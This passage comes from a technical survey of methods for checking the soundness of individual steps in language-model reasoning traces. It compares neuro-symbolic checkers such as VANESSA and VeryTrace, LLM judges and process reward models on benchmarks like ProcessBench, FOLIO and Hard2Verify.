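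Under this scheme, VANESSA checks whether working at the desk entails having passed the exam, but not whether it entails being a librarian, because "Mara is a librarian" is only a right atom. This prevents the shortcut if her being a librarian is an intermediate result. If it is the conclusion of the step, the last kind of pair in the list applies, so VANESSA does check whether working at the desk entails being a librarian, and the shortcut is possible again. VANESSA can't skip this kind of check, because some valid steps depend on it. In the Zelda example, "Zelda sold 1m units" has to match the trace's wording, "1m copies of Legend of Zelda were sold".

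### Knowledge from outside the text

VANESSA approved one invalid step because of this gap. The step's premises are that all professional tennis players are athletes and that Djokovic is an athlete, and its conclusion is that Djokovic is a professional tennis player. The model classified "Djokovic is an athlete" as entailing the conclusion. The solver then proved the conclusion from that fact and the new implication, without using the premise about tennis players.

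Sadeddine and Suchanek think the model had probably learned in training that Djokovic plays tennis professionally. Replacing his name with an unknown one would test this explanation. Faulty entailments were the main source of VANESSA's false acceptances, and they were especially common when the conclusion was true in the real world.

The pairing strategy does not prevent leaks at a rule's condition. In another step, the premises were that Djokovic is a Grand Slam champion and that celebrities are well paid, and the conclusion was that he is well paid. The model judged that a Grand Slam champion must be a celebrity. VANESSA has to test such pairs because that is how it matches facts to the conditions of rules.

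A third case shows that it is hard to define outside knowledge. The text states that an animal is either a monkey or a bird, and that Rock is not an animal. The trace concludes that Rock is neither a monkey nor a bird. DeBERTa classified "Rock is not an animal" as contradicting "Rock is a monkey", so VANESSA accepted the step. Sadeddine and Suchanek count this as an error because the text never states that monkeys are animals. But they also give "Alex plays football" and "Alex does sports" as an example of proper entailment, without requiring the text to state that football is a sport. Replacing names with placeholders might prevent the errors about Djokovic, but would not settle which facts about monkeys are part of the word's meaning.

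*Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks* (2023) calls the underlying tendency "attestation bias", meaning that a model is more likely to accept a conclusion that its training data probably contained, whatever the premise. The researchers estimate whether the data contained a conclusion by asking the model separately if it is true, false or unknown. A checker could ask the same question to find entailment verdicts worth rechecking.

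Stronger models seem much less prone to the problem. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 syllogisms. They measured how much more accurate each was when validity and believability agreed than when they conflicted. The difference was 0.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which judged 99.6% of the syllogisms correctly, and 12.9 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a close relative of the model in VANESSA.

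The larger figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Poddar and colleagues count conclusions with made-up words as unbelievable, so about three quarters of the "agreeing" syllogisms are invalid and about three quarters of the "conflicting" ones are valid. A model that rejects too many valid syllogisms will therefore show a difference even if it ignores believability. Given Llama 3.1 8B's published precision and recall, this effect alone would produce about 14 points. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it would produce only about 2 of the 12.5 points measured, so belief probably influenced that model.

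The kind of question also matters. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, gave a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters three different jobs on 500 syllogisms:

| Job of the model | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the syllogism in English | 84.2% | 14.67 |
| Translate it, then judge the formulas | 79.2% | 20.21 |
| Translate it and leave the decision to Prover9 | 95.8% | 2.28 |

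The content effect averages two differences in accuracy, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments. Because of chance, it is rarely zero even for an unbiased system. By Kartáč and colleagues' formula, an unbiased system with 95.8% accuracy would score about 2 on a set of this size if its four groups were equal in size. Having the model write formulas did not improve its judgments, but using a prover to decide validity removed nearly all of the measurable effect. VANESSA's model answers a smaller question than a translator, which has to say what a sentence means, but it still has to judge whether one statement follows from another, and belief can interfere with that judgment.

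### VeryTrace: a trace as a program

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) divides the work according to what a computer can execute. It turns the whole trace into a program, checks the calculations mechanically, and has a language model "audit" the parts written in words.

A language model first reads only the question. It lists the starting facts, the assumptions, the initial values of variables and the constraints. Some constraints apply throughout, such as "the robot never enters cell (2, 4)", and others only at the end, such as "the robot reaches its goal". A second call to the model then rewrites the trace in steps of four types:

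- ASSUME takes a premise from the context.
- COMPUTE assigns a new value to a variable.
- DEDUCE draws a conclusion in words.
- CONCLUDE gives the answer.

Suppose that the robot starts at (3, 4) and the trace moves it one cell west. In simplified form, the step is:

```
COMPUTE  position = [position[0] - 1, position[1]]
update   position = [2, 4]
```

The verifier evaluates the first line with the old position and gets [2, 4], which matches the update. If the update had been [1, 4], the verifier would have reported a calculation error. It then evaluates the constraint `position != [2, 4]`, which is false, so the trace fails even though the arithmetic is right.

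A language model still makes many of the other checks:

| Check | Made by |
|---|---|
| Each step has the required parts and cites only earlier steps | Program |
| A calculation gives the stated value | Program |
| The variables meet a constraint written as an expression | Program |
| The variables meet a constraint written in words | Language model |
| An assumption is consistent with the context | Language model |
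| A deduction follows from its premises | Language model |
| The final answer follows from the earlier claims | Language model |

Each deduction has a pattern label, such as modus ponens, or "direct" if no other pattern fits. VANESSA's solver would apply modus ponens mechanically, but here the audit model checks whether the step follows the pattern.

The share of checks done by a program varies by task. On competition mathematics, a program made 80.7% of the computation checks but only 10.8% of the constraint checks. On questions about family relations, the shares were 2.8% and 0.8%.

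Two features give the neural part more influence than the table suggests. First, a DEDUCE step can also change variables. In one of the prompt's examples, a deduction moves a west-facing robot from (3, 4) to (2, 4). If the audit model accepts a wrong move, the program will test all later constraints against the wrong position.

The other is about invented premises. Zhong and colleagues extract the context before giving the model the trace, so that it cannot leave out a constraint that the trace violates. But in the translation step, they prompt the model to add any further assumptions the trace relies on. "Every caretaker is a librarian" could enter the context this way, and the audit would only check whether it is consistent with that context.

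### What the mechanical checks add

Zhong and colleagues tested whether VeryTrace helps models reach correct answers. When a trace failed, the model received the error report and tried again, up to five times. The tasks were 30 problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, 300 tasks of planning a robot's route through a grid, and questions from CLUTRR, which asks how characters in a story are related. The paper reports 1,048 CLUTRR questions, but the percentages in its main comparison are all consistent with a total of 300.

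The baselines were plain chain of thought, Chain-of-Verification, in which the model writes and answers questions about its own draft, and Natural Program, the method of Ling and colleagues. These are the percentages of right answers when Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking did both the reasoning and the checking:

| Method | AIME 2025 | Planning | Family relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain chain of thought | 83.3 | 60.3 | 36.0 |
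| Chain-of-Verification | 86.7 | 70.0 | 70.3 |
| Natural Program | 83.3 | 68.3 | 58.3 |
| VeryTrace | 90.0 | 89.3 | 70.0 |

The method beats the best baseline on AIME by only one problem. It has a large lead in planning but none on family relations, where almost none of the work is mechanical. Llama 3.3 70B improved by almost as many points in planning, from 8.7% to 36.3%, but the stronger Qwen model checked its work, which may explain part of the gain.

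When audits replaced the mechanical checks of calculations and constraints, the system solved two fewer AIME problems and averaged 86.7% in planning, against 90.3% for the full system in the same experiment. The mechanical checks helped by 7 points in the medium grids and 5 in the large ones, but not in the small ones. Most of the improvement over plain chain of thought therefore came from other parts of the method, such as the structured program and the repeated attempts.

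Zhong and colleagues also tested the verifier without repairs on the GSM8K part of ProcessBench. It accepted 9.7% of the faulty solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. These are good results, but school arithmetic suits the method. The audit model may do worse on purely verbal deductions. When Poddar and colleagues prompted the same Qwen model for one-word verdicts on syllogisms, it accepted almost no invalid ones but also only 43% of the valid ones.

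### What one wrong answer can cause

Sadeddine and Suchanek tested Llama 3 8B on three tasks of different sizes, so the results can be compared directly. The table shows precision and recall for valid steps, first on traces that a larger Llama 3 model generated for FOLIO, then on EntailmentBank steps with inserted negations.

| What Llama 3 8B does | FOLIO: precision / recall | EntailmentBank: precision / recall |
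|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VANESSA, fully symbolic) | 0.97 / 0.26 | 0.78 / 0.04 |
| Compares simple sentences (VANESSA) | 0.81 / 0.64 | 0.76 / 0.69 |
| Translates the step into logic (LINC) | 0.87 / 0.55 | 0.76 / 0.26 |
| Judges the whole step | 0.74 / 0.89 | 0.67 / 0.99 |

On FOLIO, the three neural options have almost the same F0.5, between 0.76 and 0.78, so the narrow questions change the mix of errors more than the overall score. On EntailmentBank, where the wording varies more, VANESSA scores much higher than translation (0.74 against 0.55). LINC produced an error on 45% of those steps, and each error counted as a rejection. A stronger translator would probably reduce this gap.

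The methods also tend to make opposite errors. A false entailment gives VANESSA's solver an extra formula, which usually lets it prove more and so typically leads to a false acceptance. A missed entailment causes a false alarm. In full translation, a wrong formula replaces the right one, so a proof that needed the right one fails, which causes a false alarm. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) had a language model extract the form of each syllogism and used Z3 to check its validity. The verdict was right for 97.6% of the invalid syllogisms but only 52.2% of the valid ones. Random translation errors rarely make an invalid argument valid. This protection is weaker in a pipeline like *VeriCoT*, which generates premises to make a step follow.

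The designs also differ in how far a mistake can spread. VANESSA collects entailments separately for each step, so a false one affects only that step's verdict. VeriCoT adds the formula of each approved step to the list that later steps can rely on. In VeryTrace, a wrong value stays in the program's variables until another step changes it.

Translation can also be divided into small jobs. In *Prove What You Can* (Canoğlu and Qara, 2026), a model proposes a proof, then translates each derivation separately, with only the premises it cites. Prover9 tests each derivation, and the system drops any that Prover9 cannot prove. If the model's answer was "uncertain", the prover tries to settle the question with the premises and the surviving derivations. Across five models, including GPT-5 Nano and Grok 4.3, this method averaged 88.4% accuracy on FOLIO, compared with 77.5% for translating each problem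 as a whole. On the simpler ProofWriter, the two methods were about equally accurate.

Dropping derivations that the prover cannot prove works well for answering questions, but it does not identify errors. It removes invalid derivations and badly translated ones without distinguishing between them, and Canoğlu and Qara explicitly do not treat a failed proof as evidence against the model. Their system also keeps every "true" or "false" answer the model gives, even if none of the derivations behind it passes.

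## Neural judges and step scorers

Neural judges read each step as text rather than as a formula, so they can assess sentences that no solver or proof assistant could parse. However, each verdict is a prediction based on patterns the model learned in training, and no rule guarantees that it is right.

### Classifiers, prompted judges and trained scorers

An entailment classifier is a fairly small neural network that takes two texts and outputs probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutral. VANESSA uses one to compare single atoms. To check a whole step, a program joins all the premises into the first text and uses the conclusion as the second. For the earlier argument, the first text would be "Mara is a librarian or a caretaker. Mara is not a caretaker", and the second "Mara is a librarian". The step passes if entailment gets the highest probability. Here the classifier has to rule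 out the caretaker option, whereas VANESSA leaves that to its solver.

Developers train entailment classifiers on large sets of labelled text pairs. The first text in each pair is typically a sentence or two, so a step with five premises is unlike most of the training data. Classifiers also learn shortcuts. For example, a classifier may report that "The librarian thanked the caretaker" entails "The caretaker thanked the librarian" because the two sentences share words. The HANS test set is designed to detect this shortcut.

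An LLM judge needs only a prompt and no special training. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) reproduces a typical prompt. The model receives the problem and the numbered steps, and returns a short justification and a yes-or-no verdict for each step. Under the prompt's definition of an error, the model must reject any step that builds on an earlier mistake, whereas Sadeddine and Suchanek would call such a step sound if it follows from the earlier conclusion.

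A process reward model (PRM) is a language model that developers have trained further on labelled steps. It receives the question and the trace up to step i, and outputs a score rᵢ between 0 and 1. The label yᵢ is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a faulty one. Training reduces the cross-entropy loss

−Σᵢ [yᵢ log rᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − rᵢ)]

which penalizes confident mistakes most. For a correct step, a score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss and a score of 0.1 adds 2.30. A basic PRM gives no reason for its score, which may change if someone rewords the step.

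### How much of the trace to show

A judge that reads the whole trace can adopt its mistakes. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the open model Qwen3-8B. The solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, when the right result is x + 59. The judge repeated the solution's working instead of recalculating it, and accepted the step.

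They suspected that the judge was already leaning towards a verdict before it wrote the check. To test this, they had it assess the same faulty solutions many times and recorded its internal state at the paragraph break just before the check of the faulty step. They then subtracted the average state in runs that accepted the step from the average in runs that rejected it. Adding this difference to the internal state in new runs made the judge stricter, and it found the right result, x + 59. But adding it for every solution also caused more false alarms, so their final method first estimates whether a solution is correct and then pushes the judge towards leniency or strictness accordingly.

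Another remedy is to show the judge only the premises that a step relies on. In Natural Program, the format that Ling and colleagues introduced, the model numbers every statement and cites the numbers of the premises behind each step. A separate call to the model, given only those premises, then checks the step. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (2025), by Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, extends this to traces without citations. Its method, PARC, uses a language model to link each step to the earlier statements it needs, which turns the trace into a graph. A judge then checks each step against the statements linked to it.

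This matches the definition of soundness used here and prevents the rest of the trace from influencing the judge. However, the verdict depends on the list of premises. If the list omits something the step needs, the judge may reject a sound step, or it may fail to detect the omission, which is a common weakness of LLM judges. The judge also cannot detect contradictions between the conclusion and sentences outside the list.

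### Where an error begins and where it shows

Suppose that an archive has 48 staff. A quarter are caretakers, two thirds of the others are librarians, and the rest are trainees, who share three desks equally. The question is how many trainees sit at each desk. A model writes:

- Step 1: A quarter of 48 is 12, so there are 12 caretakers.
- Step 2: Two thirds of 48 is 32, so there are 32 librarians.
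- Step 3: 48 − 12 − 32 = 4, so there are 4 trainees.
- Step 4: 4 / 3 = 1⅓, so 1⅓ trainees sit at each desk.

Step 4 looks wrong because its answer includes a third of a trainee, but its division is correct. The error began in Step 2, which takes two thirds of all staff instead of two thirds of the 36 others. The correct numbers are 24 librarians and 12 trainees, with four trainees at each desk. The multiplication in Step 2 is also correct, so a judge that mainly checks calculations will pass Step 2 and flag Step 4. That judge would get no credit on ProcessBench, which accepts only the exact first error.

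Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, designed a method called PRO for such cases. It prompts an ordinary language model, without further training, and works on blocks of one or more steps:

1. The model checks each block in two directions. The incoming check asks whether the block follows from the question and the accepted blocks before it. The outgoing check asks whether the block can serve as a premise for the next one. A block that passes the incoming check but fails the outgoing one is a "mismatch".
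2. PRO splits each mismatched block and its successor into smaller units and checks them again. The earliest block that still has a problem, or that failed the incoming check, is where the error shows.
3. The model proposes up to five blocks from the whole trace as possible origins. PRO keeps the block where the error shows on this list.
4. The model rewrites each candidate to repair it, and PRO repeats the checks.
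5. The model chooses the origin, taking into account the order of the blocks, where the error showed, and which repairs worked.

In the archive trace, with one step per block, Step 3 should pass the incoming check but fail the outgoing one, because four trainees cannot share three desks equally. This reveals the error one step earlier than a forward check would. Step 2 should then be among the candidates, with the repair "two thirds of 36 is 24".

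The published repair test compares the repaired block with the next block of the original trace. In this example, Step 3 still subtracts 32, so it conflicts with the repaired Step 2 even though the repair is correct. The model would have to choose Step 2 despite the conflict.

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that adding the outgoing check never makes an error show up later and sometimes makes it show up earlier. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because the extra check can only add suspected steps. The proof does not show that PRO finds the true origin of an error, so that claim depends on the experiments.

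PRO was tested on the 400 GSM8K solutions in ProcessBench. A holistic judge reads the whole solution once, while GoV, an earlier method, checks blocks in order, using only what comes before each one. The first number in each cell is the percentage of faulty solutions in which the method found the exact first error, and the second is the percentage of correct solutions it accepted.

| Method | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Llama 3.3 70B |
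|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic | 45.9 / 98.5 | 65.7 / 93.3 | 80.7 / 79.3 | 68.6 / 94.3 |
| PARC | 58.0 / 83.9 | 68.6 / 75.1 | 77.8 / 82.9 | 63.8 / 89.1 |
| GoV | 68.1 / 94.8 | 71.0 / 97.4 | 79.7 / 95.3 | 68.6 / 93.3 |
| PRO | 68.1 / 94.3 | 76.8 / 90.7 | 80.7 / 95.3 | 70.5 / 92.8 |

PRO found many more errors than holistic judging with the smallest model. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the two methods found the same number of errors, but PRO accepted more correct solutions. The holistic figures come from the benchmark's leaderboard, not from a new run. With every model, PARC found fewer errors than PRO and raised more false alarms, and incomplete lists of premises would cause both.

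PRO leads GoV by only about 0.6 points on average when the two percentages are combined into ProcessBench's F1. Both methods check the trace in pieces, so most of PRO's advantage over holistic judging seems to come from that, and little from tracing errors back.

PRO's parts also work only in combination. With Qwen2.5-32B, the full method found 68.1% of first errors. Removing the outgoing check, the refinement and the final choice together lowered this to 56.3%, but removing only one part lowered it more, to 50.7% without the refinement and 44.9% without the final choice.

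The best evidence that tracing errors back helps comes from an arithmetic task with adjustable depth. With Llama 3.3 70B, GoV scored slightly higher than PRO on the smallest problems (99.4% against 98.4%), but PRO scored higher on the largest (56.5% against 46.6%), where errors have more steps to spread through.

Treating later steps as wrong because of an earlier error can multiply false alarms. In one trace in *When the Chain Breaks*, the pipeline's fact-checker wrongly refuted a claim about triangular numbers because it had retrieved a similar but different claim. The pipeline then flagged 18 steps in a row. Over the whole test, 44% of the pipeline's false alarms were inherited this way.

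### ProcessBench and harder tests

ProcessBench has 3,400 solutions, and early scores on it varied widely. *R-PRM* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2025) lists an average F1 of 61.9 for GPT-4o and 87.9 for o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. Math-Shepherd, an early PRM with 7 billion parameters, reached only 31.5.

Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, does about as well as o1-mini on the easier half. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, tested it as a judge on 200 solutions from the GSM8K and MATH parts. The model located the first error exactly in 85 of the 100 faulty solutions, came within one step in 94, and recognized 97 of the 100 correct ones, for an F1 of about 91.

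Theron gave the judge a reference solution and the right answer, which a detector normally lacks. Even so, o1-mini's averages on the same two parts were about 86% and 97%. These samples are too small to distinguish the two models, so this half of ProcessBench is no longer useful for comparing strong judges. Some of the remaining misses probably occurred because it is unclear which step is the first wrong one, since nine of the 15 were off by one step.

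Theron used the judge to test whether models notice their own errors as they write. Four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters solved problems and stated their confidence after each step. At the first wrong step, their average confidence was between 95% and 99.9%. Confidence dropped by 10 points or more at fewer than 9% of errors in one model and fewer than 2% in the others. A model's stated confidence is therefore a poor substitute for a separate judge. False alarms while a model is writing can also do harm. When Theron inserted a low confidence rating after a correct step, the share of problems solved fell by up to 22.8 percentage points.

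Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, built a harder test from 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended answer. The solutions came from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent more than 500 hours labelling 1,860 steps and marked 780 as wrong, including steps that build on an earlier mistake or lack sufficient support. The table shows F1, as ProcessBench defines it, for judging every step and for finding the first error.

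| Judge | Every step | First error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 74.6 | 60.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.4 | 39.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 35.5 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 2.5 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 37.3 on this benchmark, less than half its 78.3 on ProcessBench. Pandit and colleagues found that weak judges failed because they marked nearly every step as correct.

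In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on judging every step. GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 71.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5. Gemini 3.1's score is lower than Gemini 2.5's, but the two are not directly comparable because the prompts differed. Under the new prompt, the judge must list specific defects and the steps they concern. A judge that reports a defect only where it begins will miss the later steps that *Hard2Verify* also counts as wrong. This could explain why Opus 4.6 found only 62.5% of the wrong steps, although 81.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong. The new prompt lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 1.4 points, but other models may be more sensitive to it.

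The same researchers combined three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b into a jury. Each copy assessed the solution separately, and then either the copies debated their findings or another model call consolidated them. The jury scored up to 12 points higher than Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 8% to 16% of the cost of Opus 4.6. The gain came mostly from finding more of the wrong steps, which makes sense if each copy misses different ones.

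Strong judges still make mistakes on advanced mathematics. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), which tests verdicts on whole proofs, GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it was too strict, and accepted 112 invalid ones. Locating errors is also hard outside mathematics. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps by AI agents that search the web, call programs or serve customers. The best of 20 judges, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, agreed with the experts on the first harmful step, or that there was none, in 65.8% of traces.

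### Where step scorers get their labels

A PRM can learn to detect unsound steps only if its training labels mark them. The most direct way to get such labels is from human annotators. OpenAI's PRM800K dataset has human labels for about 800,000 steps in mathematical solutions. These labels are expensive, and annotators often disagree.

Math-Shepherd made a cheaper method popular. A language model continues the trace several times from the step in question, and the label is the share of continuations that reach the known right answer:

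q = (number of continuations with the right answer) / n

The right answer in the archive example is four trainees per desk. Seven of eight continuations might reach it after Step 1, but only one of eight after Step 2. The labels would be 0.88 and 0.13, and the drop would reveal the error in Step 2.

However, as Pandit and colleagues point out, this method measures whether a step can lead to the right answer, not whether the step is correct. An invalid step would get a high label if most of its continuations made a second mistake that cancelled the first, as in the example of Mara and the archive key. A valid step in a hard problem gets a low label if the model rarely finishes the solution. The method is also slow, since a ten-step trace needs 80 continuations at eight per step.

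Other developers use a stronger model to label the steps or filter the labels, so the PRM can inherit that model's mistakes. Developers can also train a PRM without step labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes one that beat an LLM judge by 8 to 14 F1 points, depending on the part of ProcessBench.

### Training on formally checked steps

FoVer, the method in *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification*, gets its labels from Z3 and Isabelle. A language model writes the training traces directly in formal notation, which largely avoids the risk of mistranslating English steps.

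In one example, the premises are A → B, B → C and A, and the goal is C. The model writes two steps:

- Step 1: ((A → B) ∧ A) → B
- Step 2: (B ∧ (A → B)) → C

FoVer checks that each step uses only the given premises and earlier results, then applies the refutation test. For Step 1, it tests whether A → B, A and ¬B can all be true together. They can't, so the label is "correct". For Step 2, it tests B, A → B and ¬C in the same way. These are all true if A and B are true and C is false, so the label is "incorrect". The goal follows from the premises, but Step 2 cites A → B instead of B → C. Labelling steps by whether their continuations reach the right answer could easily miss this error.

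The researchers collected 40,000 steps written by Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, half of them faulty. Z3 checked the 20,000 steps from logic problems, and Isabelle checked the other 20,000, which came from formal proofs about school-level word problems. The researchers then trained the same two models to label each step "correct" or "incorrect".

Two kinds of test measured how far this training carries over to ordinary language. The tests on ProcessBench measured how often a scorer ranks a correct step above a faulty one (AUROC), where guessing gives 50%. In the other tests, the scorer picked one of seven solutions to each problem, judging each by its lowest-scoring step. The result is the percentage of right answers.

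| Test | Llama 3.1 8B: before / after | Qwen 2.5 7B: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking steps on ProcessBench | 67.4 / 77.3 | 75.9 / 85.8 |
| Picking solutions: logic in English | 48.9 / 50.6 | 54.2 / 56.6 |
| Picking solutions: mathematics | 53.0 / 54.7 | 64.8 / 66.2 |
| Picking solutions: natural language inference | 47.8 / 55.6 | 58.4 / 58.4 |
| Picking solutions: knowledge questions without mathematics | 56.8 / 54.8 | 58.0 / 60.4 |
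| Picking solutions: schedules, tracking and sorting | 74.0 / 80.0 | 69.7 / 70.7 |

Llama and Qwen both became about 10 points better at ranking steps in mathematical solutions written in ordinary language. The gains in picking solutions were much smaller for logic and mathematics. On tasks unlike the training data, Llama improved a lot at inference and at puzzles about schedules, tracking and sorting, but Qwen's changes were not statistically significant. For the newer Qwen 3 4B, the average over five tests rose only from 86.5% to 87.2%, and the GSM8K score fell. The training therefore carries over to other tasks, but it seems to help weaker models most.

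On the tasks unlike its training data, FoVer was competitive with PRMs whose labels came from people or sampled continuations. The ProcessBench figures compare each model only with its own untrained version, so they do not show whether formal labels are better than those other labels for mathematics.

Two examples show that training helped the scorer catch an error but also made it penalize a harmless step. In a puzzle, Sarah was at the office from 11am to 2pm, and the trace concluded that she could have gone to an art show only during those hours. Training lowered this step's score from 0.94 to 0.06. It also lowered the score from 1.00 to 0.68 for a harmless step that rounded 5.444… to 5.44. The formal training data probably contain few errors like Step 2 of the archive trace, where the calculation is right but the model misread the English.

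### Scorers that reason before they score

She et al. built R-PRM, which writes an analysis of each step before scoring it. The analysis covers the earlier steps, the current step's purpose and the source of its data, its consistency with the earlier steps, and its calculations. R-PRM then answers "yes" or "no" to whether the step is correct.

She et al. had Llama 3.3 70B write four analyses of each case they took from PRM800K. They kept the roughly 289,000 analyses whose verdict matched the human label and trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on them. They then trained the model to prefer analyses with correct verdicts over analyses with incorrect ones.

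This selection has the same flaw as judging a trace by its answer, because neither round checked the reasons behind the verdicts. An analysis can reach the right verdict for a wrong reason, and with only two possible verdicts, even a random guess is right half the time.

When R-PRM scores a step, it writes K analyses, ten by default, and averages the probability of "yes":

Rᵢ = (1/K) Σₖ P("yes" | question, steps 1 to i, analysis k)

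If five analyses gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.7, the score would be 0.7. Averaging reduces the effect of one bad analysis, but a ten-step trace needs 100 analyses at the default setting.

R-PRM scored 70.4 on ProcessBench, against 56.5 for a Qwen scorer of the same size that learned from PRM800K without written analyses. Some of this gain may come from the larger Llama model that wrote the examples. Another Qwen scorer of the same size, trained on 1.8 million examples with labels from sampled continuations and an LLM judge, scored 73.5 without written analyses. The extra round of training on preferences made R-PRM stricter. On Omni-MATH, the share of first errors it found rose from 40.1% to 55.5%, but the share of correct solutions it accepted fell from 75.5% to 65.6%.

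In *GPRM*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) also give a step scorer its own verdicts on the earlier steps and the text of the later steps. Without the later steps, the scorer located the first error correctly in 49.2% of cases, chose the wrong step in 37.6% and missed the error in 13.2%. With them, the share of wrong choices fell to 15.7%. Zhang and colleagues' main explanation is that exploratory steps can look like mistakes until the solution uses them.

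Their model with 14 billion parameters scored 75.8 on ProcessBench, and the one with 4 billion scored 74.3. GenPRM, an earlier scorer with 7 billion parameters that also reasons first but has neither addition, scored the same as the smaller model. The two additions thus let a 4-billion model match a 7-billion one, but they raised the best score only slightly. They also mean that a wrong verdict on an early step becomes part of the input for every later one, and that the scorer can judge a step in an unfinished trace only if something completes the trace first.

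## Which errors each method catches

The results so far come from different traces, labels and models, so a solver's score in one experiment is hard to compare with a judge's score in another. Sadeddine and Suchanek ran all three families of methods on the same labelled steps, which allows a direct comparison.

### One set of steps for all three families

Their benchmark has 1,409 traces with 5,194 steps from four sources:

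| Source | Kind of problem | Origin of the steps | Steps | Valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | Short sentences generated by a program | Correct proofs with inserted errors | 2,262 | 48–53% |
| ProntoQA | Made-up categories | Mixtral, Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 438 | 41–70% |
| FOLIO | Logic problems written by experts | Mixtral, Llama 2 and Llama 3 | 1,714 | 51–67% |
| EntailmentBank | School science in varied wording | Correct proofs with inserted errors | 780 | 47–52% |

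Sadeddine and Suchanek inserted errors by adding a "not" to a premise or conclusion, deleting a premise, or replacing a premise or conclusion with an irrelevant sentence. EntailmentBank has no deleted premises.

They labelled the steps themselves and agreed on 98.6% of the labels. The physics annotators mentioned earlier had only 43% agreement on the exact faulty step. Agreement is probably higher here because every step is short and lists its premises.

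The neural models were Llama 3 8B, a DeBERTa classifier trained for natural language inference, and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their scores are useful mainly for showing which kinds of error each design misses. They do not measure what a current judge can do, because all three models are small or old by now.

No method was best on every dataset. Excluding GPT-3.5, fully symbolic VANESSA had the highest Somers' D on ProofWriter, LINC on ProntoQA, VANESSA with DeBERTa or LINC on FOLIO, and DeBERTa judging whole steps on EntailmentBank.

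### What gets past each checker

The FOLIO traces by Llama 3 are the most informative part, because a model made the errors itself and Sadeddine and Suchanek examined the wrongly approved steps by hand. Of the 606 steps, 67% are valid and about 200 are invalid. The first column of figures below is theirs, and the rest is calculated from their figures. The share caught is one minus the wrongly approved steps divided by 200, and the share of false alarms is one minus recall.

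| Method | Invalid steps approved | Invalid steps caught | Valid steps rejected | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VANESSA, fully symbolic | 1 | 99% | 74% | 25 |
| LINC with Llama 3 | 31 | 85% | 45% | 40 |
| VANESSA with DeBERTa | 36 | 82% | 44% | 38 |
| VANESSA with Llama 3 | 61 | 70% | 36% | 34 |
| DeBERTa, judging the whole step | 75 | 63% | 38% | 25 |
| Llama 3, judging the whole step | 125 | 38% | 11% | 27 |

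(The published precision of fully symbolic VANESSA implies about three approved invalid steps instead of one, which hardly changes its rate.)

The last column is the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, the same difference as Somers' D in the first section's scoring example. Fully symbolic VANESSA rejects nearly every step it cannot match word for word, while Llama 3 accepts nearly every step that sounds right, yet the two separate valid from invalid steps about equally well. The three neuro-symbolic methods do better than either. With only 200 invalid steps, gaps of a few points among those three could be chance.

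A strict checker can still be uninformative. By the same calculation, the ProntoQA parser caught about 79% of the invalid steps, but it also rejected 80% of the valid ones. The final answer is not a good guide to a step's validity either. A baseline that approves a step only if the trace's final answer is right would catch about 46% of the invalid steps and reject 31% of the valid ones.

LINC's row needs correcting, but the published figures allow only a rough estimate. Its translations failed to run on 24% of these steps, and Sadeddine and Suchanek counted each failure as a rejection. If the failures were equally common among valid and invalid steps, LINC caught about 48 invalid steps only because their translations failed, and more than half of its false alarms had the same cause. Among the steps whose translations ran, it would have caught about 80% of the invalid ones and rejected only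 28% of the valid ones.

The methods also accept unsound steps for different reasons. Sadeddine and Suchanek traced all 31 of LINC's false acceptances to the translation. For VANESSA, they attributed 50 of 61 false acceptances with Llama 3 and 27 of 36 with DeBERTa to the entailment model. They attributed the rest to sentence splitting, but found that a bad split led to a false acceptance only when the entailment model also made a mistake.

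VANESSA's own proof rules also made a large difference here. With a conventional solver instead, VANESSA with Llama 3 would have approved about 126 invalid steps, twice as many, while rejecting nearly as many valid ones. Its verdicts would have been only slightly better than random.

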